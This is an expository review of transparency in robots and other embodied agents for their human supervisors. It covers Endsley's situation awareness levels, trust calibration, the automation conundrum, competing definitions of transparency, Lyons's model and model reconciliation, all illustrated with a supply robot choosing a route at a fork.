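# Transparency of Robots and Other Embodied Agents to Their Human Operators: Definitions, Situation Awareness Models and Interface Design

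## What does an operator need to know about a robot, and what is situation awareness?

Researchers in robot transparency study how designers can keep a person informed about a machine that acts largely by itself but remains that person's responsibility. The person needs to know what the machine is doing, why, and what will happen next. Researchers loosely call a machine transparent when its screens, signals or movements provide this knowledge, although they disagree about the exact definition. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and takes much of its vocabulary from aviation, where pilots had to keep track of their autopilots long before such robots came into use.

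Suppose a small tracked robot is carrying medical supplies to a field post three kilometres away. Its operator has a map, a camera feed and a stop button, and is also looking after two other robots. At a fork, the robot goes right instead of following the approved route to the left. Forty metres further on, the right-hand track runs onto an embankment too narrow for the robot to turn round. At two metres per second, the robot will get there in 20 seconds. The operator can let it continue or stop it.

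The map shows a marker to the right of the fork. The robot may have turned on purpose or slid, or its position signal may have drifted while it is really on the left-hand track. The operator therefore needs to know what the robot is doing. A message such as "turning right, still heading for the post" would explain that, but the operator also needs to know the reason for the turn to decide whether to press the button. The detour is sensible if a fallen tree blocks the left-hand track but a mistake if the robot's software has classified tall grass as a wall, and the two cases look the same on the map. Even a detour with a good reason may end badly, because the longer route could drain the battery a kilometre short of the post. If the operator stops the robot, though, the supplies will arrive late or not at all.

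Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, also want an automated system to convey three things to its user: what, why and what next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), working on military robotics, give nearly the same list in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They say people need to understand an agent's behaviour, the reasoning behind it and the outcomes to expect.

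### What a body adds

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues goals in an environment, which it observes through sensors and changes through actuators such as motors. An embodied agent is one with a body, such as a robot, vehicle or simulated character. The operator is the person who directs or supervises it, as opposed to a bystander who meets it on the track or a developer who wrote its software. The supply robot works under supervisory control, which means that it drives by itself while the operator sets the destination, monitors the journey and steps in when necessary. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that even very sophisticated agents often need such supervision in case of failures or unforeseen situations.

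Much of this would also apply to a program that recommends routes on a screen. But unlike a recommendation, which can wait, a robot keeps moving while its operator decides, so a delay in effect lets it continue. The robot also moves through a space that other people use, and it is heavy enough to hurt them. Some of its actions cannot be undone, and the embankment is a mild example. An operator three kilometres away sees the place mainly through the robot's own sensors, so a faulty camera or position signal affects both the robot's choice of route and the operator's means of checking it.

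### Endsley's three levels

Human factors researchers use the term situation awareness for the knowledge an operator needs. The most influential theory of it comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on fighter cockpits and published the theory's standard statement in 1995. An earlier version appeared in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), conference proceedings edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future, with each building on the one before.

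Perception means noticing the status, attributes and movement of relevant things. For the supply robot, these include its position, heading and speed, its battery charge, the fork, the embankment, and anyone walking nearby. An operator who is busy with another robot and never sees the marker leave the planned line fails at this level, and the later levels can't make up for the missed information.

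Comprehension means combining those pieces and understanding what they mean for the operator's goals. An operator who reads "heading 70 degrees, 38 metres from the embankment" comprehends the situation when they realise that the robot has left the approved route and will soon be unable to return to it. Endsley notes that a novice may perceive everything an expert perceives and still be much worse at working out what it means.

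Projection is the ability to foresee what the elements will do next, at least in the very near term. The operator works out that the robot will reach the embankment in 20 seconds, cross it, and arrive at the post eight minutes late with little charge left. This level gives the operator time to act before the event.

Situation awareness takes time to build, because speeds and trends only show over an interval. An operator who has watched the robot for ten minutes knows its recent history when it reaches the fork, but one whom an alarm has just called over has only a single snapshot and 20 seconds to work with. Awareness also covers only what is relevant to the current task, so the embankment hardly mattered while the robot was going left. Because relevance changes with the task, Endsley leaves the list of elements to be worked out for each kind of system. For autonomous machines in general,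 Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* proposes that a person should know a machine teammate's current status, its ability to perform its tasks, the effects of those tasks on other tasks and goals, and its projected actions. Ability is the easiest of these to forget, since a map can show where the robot is going without showing that its tracks grip badly on wet clay.

Situation awareness theory separates awareness from the decision that follows. Endsley illustrates the difference with the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988 and killed everyone aboard. In her reading, the failure was that the crew mistook a civilian aircraft for a hostile one, not their rule of warning a hostile aircraft and firing if it ignored the warning. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) points out that a person who understands the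 situation perfectly can still choose badly, for example because of poor training. Better information therefore makes a good decision possible but does not guarantee it.

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock, in a chapter of Gilson and colleagues' volume, object to the theory's treatment of awareness as a snapshot of what is in someone's head. They define it as the activity of building and checking a mental picture. They note that air traffic controllers often notice they are "losing the picture" while it is still happening, which would be impossible if awareness were only a snapshot. In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues founded a school that treats awareness as spread over a whole system of people and machines, so that no single person has to know everything as long as the right information reaches the right place in time. This describes a ship's bridge or a control room fairly well. At the fork,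 however, one person has the stop button, and that person has to have the information in mind within 20 seconds. Endsley's version fits this case well enough, and it usefully divides the operator's knowledge into parts that a designer can supply and an experimenter can ask about. Chen and colleagues used its three-part structure in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the information that an interface should show.

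### Mental models and trust

Comprehension and projection require a mental model as well as the information on the screen. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how the agent works, which they use to predict and judge it. An operator who sees the robot turn right, for example, needs to know how it generally behaves to infer that it has probably detected an obstacle. A mental model differs from situation awareness roughly as knowing the rules of chess differs from knowing the position on the board. The operator's model might include the facts that the robot replans whenever its laser scanner detects something taller than 30 centimetres, and that tall grass sometimes triggers this.

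With that model, a right turn beside a meadow in June looks suspicious. An operator who believes that the robot leaves its route only on a human command will misread the same turn as a hijacking or a breakdown, despite having perceived everything correctly. A good model also saves time, which is scarce here. Endsley cites Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders, who rarely compared alternative plans. Once they recognised what kind of fire they had, they knew how to respond.

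No operator has a complete model of a complicated robot, and trust partly makes up for what is missing. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from relying on the machine, which is a behaviour. An operator may distrust the detour but let it continue because another robot has tipped over and needs attention first.

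Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use resolution to mean how closely trust follows differences in capability. An operator whose confidence barely changes when the robot moves from dry gravel to wet clay has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions, so that someone can rely on the robot's steering while doubting its obstacle detection. Specificity is probably the more useful distinction for the person at the fork, who doesn't need to judge the whole robot in 20 seconds.

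Poor calibration leads to two kinds of mistake, and their standard names, misuse and disuse, come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley in 1997. Misuse is accepting the agent's advice or action when it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting it when it is right. Letting the robot drive onto the embankment because of some tall grass is misuse, and stopping it when a tree really does block the left-hand track is disuse. Lee and See give real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

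Chen and colleagues set these possibilities out in a table of single decisions. They apply the label "calibrated trust" when an operator accepts a correct action, or overrides a wrong one and corrects it properly. The table also includes the operator who rightly rejects the agent's plan but substitutes another bad one. It is useful for scoring, but "calibrated trust" is too generous a label for a single good decision. Someone who approves every detour without looking will appear perfectly calibrated for as long as the robot is right. Calibration can only be judged over many decisions, including some where the robot is wrong. As Chen and colleagues stress, a more transparent interface should therefore not be expected to raise trust in every case. If it reveals that the robot is unreliable on clay, the operator should trust the robot less there.

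### The automation conundrum

Endsley thinks that better robots make part of this harder rather than unnecessary. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an automation conundrum in which operators' situation awareness falls as designers add autonomy to a system and its reliability and robustness increase. The operators then become less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

A supervisor who steers a robot through every bend has to know where it is. A supervisor who has watched it complete 300 journeys without a fault has good reason to attend to something else, and gets little practice at recognising or handling faults. If the robot wrongly turns right at a fork on journey 301, the supervisor has 20 seconds to work out what someone steering it would already have known. Endsley wrote in her 1994 chapter that automation may increase the need for situation awareness, because people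 who no longer work actively with the information are less likely to maintain that awareness.

Suppose a robot makes a serious error on one journey in 20, and its alert operator catches nine errors in ten. One journey in 200 then ends in an uncaught error. Now suppose the manufacturer improves the robot until it errs on one journey in 100, but the operator, who has got used to its being right, catches only half of the errors. One journey in 200 still ends in an uncaught error, even though the robot is five times as reliable. The conundrum implies that nobody should calculate the safety of the robot and operator together by assuming that the operator will be as watchful as before. It does not imply that reliable robots are a bad idea, since with other numbers the improvement would greatly reduce uncaught errors.

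In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley says that the conundrum "will undermine performance and safety in many applications" for as long as success requires human oversight and intervention. It would not apply to a robot that never needed such help. For other robots, van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that transparency could restore part of the operator's awareness without giving up the benefits of automation. Experiments are needed to test this, and they require a way to measure awareness.

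### Measuring awareness and workload

Performance alone is a poor measure of situation awareness, because an operator may stop the robot for the wrong reason, or understand everything and press the button too late. Endsley's own instrument is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she describes in Gilson and colleagues' volume. The experimenter runs a simulation, freezes it at a moment the operator cannot predict, and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions on all three levels of situation awareness, such as which track the robot is on, why it left the route, and when it will arrive. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's records. Because the questions cover everything the operator ought to know, it is hard to prepare for them by watching one dial. The method requires a simulator that the experimenter can stop, and it measures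 only what the operator can recall once the screens are blank.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed at the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine, is cheaper. Operators rate the situation's demand on their attention (D), the attention that they had available to supply (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). Taylor and his colleague S. J. Selcon combine the ratings, as a working hypothesis, into one score:

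SA = U − (D − S)

Endsley objects to self-rating because people do not know what they have missed. For example, suppose two operators rate themselves from 1 to 7. One sees the robot turn right, struggles to work out why, and rates understanding 4, demand 6 and supply 6, which gives a score of 4. The other never notices the turn, has a quiet shift, and rates understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 4, which gives a score of 8, twice as high. Taylor and Selcon acknowledge the problem, but reply that the gap between demand and supply gives at least a crude estimate of what the operator does not know. In this example, the gap wrongly suggests that the operator who missed the turn knows more. Endsley suspects that self-ratings mostly measure confidence. That is worth knowing about an operator, but SART and SAGAT scores should not be treated as interchangeable.

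Taylor and Selcon argue that researchers reason in a circle if they assume that awareness depends on memory, measure it by recall, and then take good recall as proof of good awareness. A SAGAT score is most convincing when it also predicts something else, such as whether the operator stops the right robot.

Experimenters usually also want to know how much mental effort this awareness took. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental resources that a task takes up, and the usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, operators rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. Van de Merwe and colleagues recognise that showing the reason for a detour could raise or lower workload. It gives the operator one more thing to read in 20 seconds, but it may spare them the work of guessing.

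## What do researchers mean when they call a robot transparent?

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a robot transparent, and they need a definition before they can test whether transparency keeps an operator informed. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) reviewed how people who work on shared control between humans and robots use the word. They call it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings. Some of these meanings are closely related, such as being able to observe what a robot is doing and being able to predict it. Others are nearly opposites, since a robot may be called transparent because its user never notices it or because its user can see how it works.

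### Seeing-through and seeing-into

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe these opposites as "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". People see through a clean window when they look at the garden and forget the glass. They see into a watch when they look through its glass back at the gears.

Good teleoperation, in which a person drives a remote machine directly, is transparent in the seeing-through sense. The operator moves a hand controller, an arm somewhere else copies the movement, and motors in the controller push back with the forces that the arm meets. In Alonso and de la Puente's account, the system is transparent when the arm follows the controller exactly and the operator perceives the remote place without feeling the machinery in between. Engineers can write this as an equation. Mechanical impedance is roughly how strongly an object resists motion at a given speed, and in a perfectly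 transparent system the operator feels the impedance of whatever the arm is touching:

Z(felt) = Z(object)

A sponge then feels like a sponge to the operator, and a wall feels like a wall. Delay spoils the effect. If signals take half a second each way, the operator feels the wall one second after making the movement that drove the arm into it.

A similar ideal applies to exoskeletons, the powered frames that some patients wear during rehabilitation. An exoskeleton is mechanically transparent if it follows the patient's leg without pushing or dragging on it. Patients have little need for an explanation of its movements while they are walking.

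The operator needs to see into the supply robot at the fork, because the robot has made its own decision and the operator must judge it. Van de Merwe and colleagues also use "transparent" in this sense, though they suggest that "apparent" would be a better word. But an operator three kilometres away also relies on seeing through the video link, and the two kinds of transparency can conflict. Suppose the software fills gaps in the video so that the picture always looks smooth. The operator sees through the link so well that they forget it and see only the track. If the picture is two seconds old, however, the robot is already four metres further on than it appears. A stuttering picture with a clock in the corner would look worse but help the operator notice the delay.

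Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, similarly distinguish transparency-in-use, where people grasp what a machine is doing so easily that they can attend to the task, from reflective or information transparency, which means disclosing how a system functions. They want robots to have both. The two are easier to combine here than in teleoperation, because people do not have to stop noticing the robot. Someone who sees a robot arm reach for a cup notices both the robot and its aim with hardly any effort.

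Alonso and de la Puente expect seeing-into to become harder as robots become more autonomous, much as Endsley expects situation awareness to become harder. Their 2018 review found many mature algorithms for mechanical transparency (seeing-through), but only a few recent ones for making a robot observable, predictable or explainable (seeing-into). This is probably partly because engineers can measure a resistive force in newtons, but have no measure as simple for how well a person can see into a robot's decision.

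Research on supervisors mostly concerns seeing-into, but researchers in this area disagree about whether transparency is a property of the interface, the agent, or the knowledge the operator ends up with.

### Transparency as a property of the interface

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as the "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning how well the interface affords an operator's comprehension of the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In psychology, an object "affords" an action if it makes that action possible. A door handle affords pulling even when nobody is pulling it, and a screen can afford comprehension even when nobody is looking at it.

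This definition suits experimenters, as *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) illustrates. The study concerns shared autonomy, in which software infers what the user wants and blends the user's commands with its own. It varies how much information users get about the robot's internal state and the medium that presents it, but keeps the inference and blending fixed, so the same commands lead to the same behaviour. If transparency belongs to the interface, it is natural to call these variations changes in transparency.

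The best argument for the interface definition is that it separates what designers build from the effect they hope it will have. Researchers can then test whether transparency improves understanding. If transparency means understanding, that claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

Alonso and de la Puente give a weaker reason, writing that people usually consider transparency a property of interfaces because interface design and training are the main ways to improve it. But something can improve transparency without having it as a property, just as pills can improve a patient's health. Training also changes the operator, not the interface.

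Some descriptions of a transparent interface include more than showing things. Chen and colleagues collect four elements from earlier work:

- Observability means that the operator and the automation share a frame of reference.
- Directability lets the operator change the automation's assumptions and guide its problem solving.
- Adaptability means committing resources in steps, with room to respond if circumstances change.
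- Broadening lets the operator compare several solutions in a "what if" mode.

Directability and adaptability are mainly about control. The operator at the fork may fully understand the detour but have only a stop button to respond with. Calling such a robot transparent but hard to direct seems clearer than calling it half transparent.

### Transparency as a property of the agent or its design

An interface can be clear and complete but still give a false account of the robot's reasoning. Suppose the supply robot's screen shows "obstacle on left-hand track" after every right turn, because a programmer wrote one message for all of them. The operator understands the message at once, but it gives the wrong reason if the robot turned because its position signal had drifted. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody comprehends an agent's reasoning by reading a false account of it, but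 an evaluator who examines only the screen cannot tell whether the account is true.

This is the best argument for making transparency a property of the agent, since an evaluator then has to check that what the robot reports matches what happened inside it. Andreas Theodorou, Robert Wortham and Joanna Bryson worked on such an approach at the University of Bath. Alonso and de la Puente quote Theodorou and his colleagues, who define transparency as "a mechanism to expose the decision-making of a robot". A designer has to build this mechanism into the control software, for example by making it send out a record of each decision as it is made. *Robot transparency trust and utility* explains that as robots' reasoning becomes more complex, even their designers struggle to find faults from behaviour alone, and non-specialists struggle to form useful mental models.

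*Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) also treats transparency as a property of the robot, namely its ability to communicate "its intentions, uncertainties, and unexpected events" to its human partner. The paper's framework for a meat-cutting robot includes a method for estimating the uncertainty of completed cuts, LEDs that signal during the work, and a screen that shows upcoming cuts. The estimate is as important as the lights, because a robot can't communicate its uncertainty unless it can measure it.

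Other definitions of this type cover far more than an operator could use. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) proposes four criteria for a transparent system: people should be able to inspect its algorithms, read clear explanations of its functions and limits, analyse its decisions in real time, and find out which ethical principles its designers built in. A manufacturer could largely meet three of these by publishing code and documents, which would help an inspector or a buyer. Only the analysis of decisions in real time gives the person at the fork anything new within 20 seconds.

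A robot can also reveal its state by asking questions. In active learning, the learner chooses what to ask its teacher. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argue in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* that this method is inherently transparent, because the questions reveal where the learner's underlying model is uncertain. They implemented it on a robot called Simon, which used gestures to ask a human teacher questions. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) describes transparency in this sense as the robot revealing "what is known and what is unclear".

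Chao and colleagues' idea is attractive because the teacher needs no separate display and gets the information just when they can act on it. But each question reveals only one gap in the robot's knowledge. If the supply robot keeps asking whether it may drive through tall grass but never asks about wet clay, its teacher may conclude that it can handle clay, when it may never have encountered any.

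### Transparency as the operator's knowledge

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine define transparency by its result, as providing "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system" (quoted in Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 2025). Under this definition, the operator must understand the system's actions as they happen, so a report that engineers read after an accident does not qualify.

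Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, uses "transparency" to mean "an operator's awareness" of the agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention. Bhaskara cites Chen and colleagues for this definition, although they defined transparency as a quality of the interface.

A 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds has also been described in different ways. Alonso and de la Puente quote its definition of transparency as the robot offering explanations of its actions. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, says the same study uses the word for the user's understanding of why a robot behaved unexpectedly. Even the Bath researchers use both senses. In a paper led by Wortham, transparency is the extent to which users understand the robot's "ability, intent, and situational constraints". These researchers seem to treat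 showing and understanding as one event, which causes confusion only when a display fails.

Ososky, Sanders and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants Of System Transparency And Its Influence On Trust*, describe transparency as the degree to which a system's action, or the intention behind it, is "apparent to human operators and/or observers". They draw on the dictionary meanings of "transparent", which are see-through and easy to notice or understand. In their view, transparency emerges from the human and the robot together, so it depends partly on the human's mental model. If two operators see the same screen, the supply robot's right turn is more transparent to the one who knows about the tall grass. Jessie Chen co-wrote both this paper and the 2014 report that defines transparency as a quality of the interface, so the two definitions hardly come from rival groups of researchers.

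The best argument for defining transparency as knowledge is that the operator must have that knowledge before the robot reaches the embankment. A manufacturer can always make the display more complete by adding another panel, but at some point each new panel also makes the display harder to read. Under a definition based only on what the screen contains, the manufacturer still has a reason to keep adding panels past that point.

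Definitions of this type can also include too much. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) quotes one by Silvia Tulli and colleagues, "an appropriate mutual understanding and trust that leads to effective collaboration". Under this definition, a robot that failed to help people work with it would not count as transparent, so nobody could discover that transparency fails to help.

### Lyons's model

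Lyons, who worked at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, thought earlier researchers had each studied only one part of transparency. Besides Kim and Hinds, he discusses researchers who gave users information about a system's reliability or its tendency to make errors. In one of these studies, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to use software that searched for targets in pictures of woodland. Users' trust recovered faster after an error if they knew why the software had failed.

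Lyons wanted to list all the information an operator might need. He divides it into robot-to-human transparency, which is what the system presents about itself and its surroundings, and robot-of-human transparency, which is what the system shows it has registered about the operator. He calls the groups of information "models", and the robot-to-human part has four.

The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and its general way of dealing with people. Appearance may convey some of this, as when designers make a cleaning robot look like a maid, but an automated system inside a car gives no such cue. Users should know why the robot exists and what broad rules it follows. Lyons compares these rules with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. If a robot may override a human command, for example, users should know when and why. The supply robot's operator should know before the journey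 whether the robot puts reaching the post ahead of its own survival.

The task model covers the robot's job, including its steps, the current goal, progress, errors, and what the robot can do in the present conditions. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. This is appropriate if its current goal is to check a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if its goal is to return to base. The robot might also report that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains, so that the operator could send a different machine or a human search party.

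The analytical model covers how the robot makes decisions. For example, an operator might know that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. If the operator learns that someone has compromised the sensors, they can take more manual control of the robot's navigation.

The environment model covers terrain, weather, possible hostility and time limits, and their effects on the robot. In Lyons's example, hostile forces make a robot fly higher, and it reports that its sensors work less well at that height. This model overlaps with the task model, which is illustrated by a similar example of poor sensing in mountains. The overlap is a problem for experimenters who want to test one model at a time, but not for designers who use the list as a reminder.

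The robot-of-human part has two more models. The teamwork model covers which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the human, and how much the robot may currently decide alone. Lyons points out that knowing this helps the human predict what the robot will do. At the fork, the operator mainly needs to know what the robot will do if it gets no response. A missed message causes some delay if the robot always stops before a place where it cannot turn round, but the delivery may fail if the robot always carries on.

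The human-state model covers the person's mental, emotional and physical condition. A robot that detects overload might suggest taking on more of the work until the operator recovers. It might offer help to someone who seems frustrated or afraid. If it detects dangerous fatigue, it might raise an alarm or even take control, as some car makers were already planning for drowsy drivers.

Gathering information about a person does not by itself make a robot transparent. If a car silently monitors its driver's eyes, the driver learns nothing about the car, but they do learn something if it announces that it has detected drowsiness and will brake unless they respond. Lyons includes this kind of message in transparency because he wants the system to communicate its awareness to the user. Van de Merwe and colleagues leave it out when they summarise Lyons's robot-of-human factors as information that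 passes from the human to the automation. Mazzola and colleagues call a robot's ability to interpret people "human awareness" and reserve "transparency" for people's ability to understand the robot. Their vocabulary is probably clearer. Alonso and de la Puente found that few researchers use Lyons's term, although many have built robots that recognise what a person intends or adapt to it.

In later work, Lyons and Havig define transparency as a method of establishing shared intent and shared awareness between a human and a machine. Lyons proposes doing this through training as well as interface design. The robot's purpose and the way it makes decisions do not change from minute to minute, so an operator can learn them long before a journey and have less to read at the fork.

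### A complete display that the operator does not take in

Suppose the supply robot's screen shows everything in the SAT model and the robot-to-human part of Lyons's list. It shows the right turn, the unchanged destination, the object the scanner detected on the left-hand track with a confidence of 0.7, the late arrival and the low battery. All of this matches the robot's internal log. One operator is busy freeing another robot from a ditch and never looks at the screen. Another reads every word but thinks 0.7 is the distance to the object in metres. The table shows how the definitions apply to these two operators.

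| Where transparency lies | Operator who never looks | Operator who misreads 0.7 | What an experimenter would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the interface (Chen and colleagues) | Transparent | Transparent if trained operators normally understand the display | What the display contains, and whether typical operators understand it when they look |
| In the agent (Theodorou and colleagues) | Transparent | Transparent | How closely the robot's messages match its log |
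| In the operator's knowledge (the National Academies) | Not transparent | Not transparent as regards the reason for the turn | Operators' answers about the robot's actions and reasons during the journey |

Under Ososky and colleagues' definition, it is less clear whether the robot was transparent. The detour was not apparent to the busy operator. In the dictionary sense, though, transparency depends on whether the detour was easy to notice, and that would differ between a message flashing in the middle of the screen and one in a corner behind another robot's video. Under Lyons's model, the robot-to-human part is complete, and the fault is that the robot lacked working teamwork and human-state models. With them, it would have registered that the operator was busy and could then have stopped before the embankment and waited.

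Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments suggest that such cases are common. Their participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from software that was right 80 per cent of the time. A fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle. For example, if the software had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph of the software's calculations, so a careful participant could catch the mistake. When participants could choose between displays for each mission, they picked the fuller one only 41 per cent of the time, although it caused no extra delay. Tatasciore and colleagues also think that participants in earlier studies, who were given the fuller information automatically, did not make the best use of it when checking the advice.

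The choice of definition can therefore greatly change the results. Suppose an evaluator lists ten facts that the operator needs. The display shows all ten, nine match the robot's log, and operators can report three on average. The same robot is 100, 90 or 30 per cent transparent, depending on the definition.

If transparency is what one operator knows at one moment, a robot stops being transparent whenever that operator looks away, which is odd because the robot itself hasn't changed. One could defend this definition by testing many trained operators under realistic conditions. But that would test what the robot enables people to understand, which is close to what Chen and colleagues mean by "afford". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how hard the test should be. An interface might pass when operators have one robot and plenty of time, but fail when they have three robots and 20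 seconds. The harder test is the right one for a robot that will be used in those conditions.

In experiments, it seems best to use "transparency" for the information the robot makes available, and to check this against the robot's log. Researchers can then measure the operator's knowledge separately, using the existing term "situation awareness". They also need to report how much training participants had. Lyons advises caution about studies of novices who use a robot only briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could change how people see it and rely on it. A display that an experienced operator would understand immediately may confuse a novice.

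## How do explainability and expressivity differ from transparency?

Researchers also describe robots as explainable, expressive, legible or understandable, and often mean something close to transparent. Some treat the words as synonyms. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, write "explainability (i.e., transparency)" and list the SAT model among techniques for generating explanations, although Chen and colleagues built it to sort the information an interface should show. It seems doubtful that the words are synonyms. If they were, a study of robots that explain themselves after a mission would also be evidence about displays for an operator who has 20 seconds to decide, but the robot has to do quite different things in the two situations.

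### The review by Wallkötter and colleagues

Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed research published from 2009 to 2019 to clarify the vocabulary. Their keyword search of Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, found 263 papers. The two lead authors judged each paper independently, discussed their disagreements, and kept 32. They most often excluded papers for dealing with a different topic, and excluded others because they had no embodied agent, no autonomy, or no person present.

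They then sorted the papers by the words in their titles. Ten titles used "transparency" or a related word, seven used "explainability", and two used both. Expressivity appeared in three titles, and understandability, predictability and communicability in two each. Five titles used none of these terms. The counts add up to 33, although they report keeping 32 papers.

Wallkötter and colleagues acknowledge that the terminology is inconsistent but consider the definitions largely congruent. In their view, each definition refers to a capability of the agent or a module of its system, concerns the agent's internal workings, such as its plans or intentions, and has a human as the target. They therefore propose a single definition, in which explainability is an embodied social agent's ability to give information about its inner workings through social cues, "such that an observer (target user) can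 infer how/why" it behaves as it does. They use "social cues" broadly to include text on a screen, which 12 of the papers used, as well as speech and gesture.

Not all the definitions in their own appendix fit. Alessandra Sciutti and colleagues want a robot to convey an object's weight to its human partner, but weight is a property of the object, not of the robot's inner workings. Mahdi Khoramshahi and Aude Billard want a robot to adapt its movements to those its user intends, which it could do perfectly without revealing anything.

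The way the review selected papers also meant that its expressivity papers were bound to resemble its explainability papers. The search returned only papers with some form of "transparent", "interpretable" or "explainable" in the title, abstract or keywords, and the reviewers then removed work that made robots more expressive without considering explainability. The review does establish that most of these researchers want information to pass from inside a robot to a person, but not when or how the person gets it, or what they can do with it.

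Wallkötter and colleagues also counted the effects researchers had reported. They grouped the measures into trust (mostly from questionnaires), robustness (avoiding failures) and efficiency (finishing quickly).

| Measure | Positive effect | No significant effect | Negative effect | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

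They conclude that some form of explainability seems clearly better than none, at least for trust and, with exceptions, for robustness. Results on efficiency are mixed, possibly because the time the robot spends presenting information and the person spends digesting it cancels out the time saved by avoiding mistakes.

The count is weaker support than it looks. Eight of the entries for trust, almost half, are listed without a statistical test. One of the eight is a 2017 planning paper that had no human participants, and another is a study of robot arms that did test trustworthiness and found a significant increase. Even with both entries corrected, the tally would count a study of 20 people the same as a study of 200. It also combines explanations given as text, movements and drawings, so the designer of the supply robot can't use it to choose among them.

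### Information for now and information for later

Endsley gives transparency and explainability separate roles, with transparency supporting situation awareness and explainability building mental models. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, she recommends displays that are "current and prospective", showing the operator what is happening and what is about to happen. She describes explainable AI as "primarily retrospective".

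At the fork, the operator needs a message such as "tall object on left-hand track, turning right, arriving eight minutes late". That evening, the same operator might review the journey with an engineer and learn that tall grass can trigger a detour. This explanation comes too late to help at the fork, but the next time a message mentions a "tall object", the operator will know that it may be grass. That knowledge is useful only as long as the robot keeps working in the same way. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley warns that systems which learn create new difficulties for situation awareness and mental models. If the robot later learns to ignore grass, what the operator learned from the engineer will be out of date.

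Endsley's distinction between transparency and explainability works better as one of purpose than of time. Transparency helps with the decision at hand, while explainability improves the knowledge that a person brings to later decisions, though the same sentence can do both. Timing alone does not separate them, because an operator can receive the reasons that make up Level 2 of the SAT model during the journey, and a robot can explain a plan before it starts.

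A robot can also be transparent in one sense without being explainable. If its screen displays every laser reading and every number in its control software, nothing is hidden, but the operator still can't infer why the robot turned right. A different robot might show nothing until someone asks why it turned, and then give the correct reason. That explains one decision well, but the operator still doesn't know the robot's position, battery level or next move. Some researchers expect explainable robots to do more than this. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah include the ability to describe a robot's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

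### Model reconciliation

How much a robot needs to explain depends on what the operator already believes. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complain that earlier planning software explained its decisions in a "soliloquy", entirely in terms of its own model of the world. This may satisfy a programmer who knows that model well, but other people have a different model in mind, and the differences make the plan seem strange to them. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore propose "model reconciliation", in which the robot compares the two models and corrects the human's just enough for the plan to make sense.

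A model here consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions, each with its requirements, effects and cost. The robot uses both its own model and an estimate of what the human thinks that model is.

Suppose the supply robot has to cross a river to reach the field post. The road over the bridge takes 25 minutes, an old quarry road takes 30, and a route through a ford takes 35. The robot's model differs from the operator's in four facts:

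- The bridge closed this morning.
- The gate to the quarry road, which the operator believes is locked, is open.
- The far end of the quarry road is under water.
- The robot has a new camera.

The robot plans to use the ford. In its own model this is the cheapest plan, because neither of the other routes is passable. It then works out what the same plan costs in the operator's model. The ford still takes 35 minutes there, but the bridge appears to be open and takes only 25. The plan therefore looks ten minutes too long. Chakraborti and colleagues count a plan as needing an explanation whenever

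C(plan, human's model) > C*(human's model)

where C is the plan's cost and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan that the model allows.

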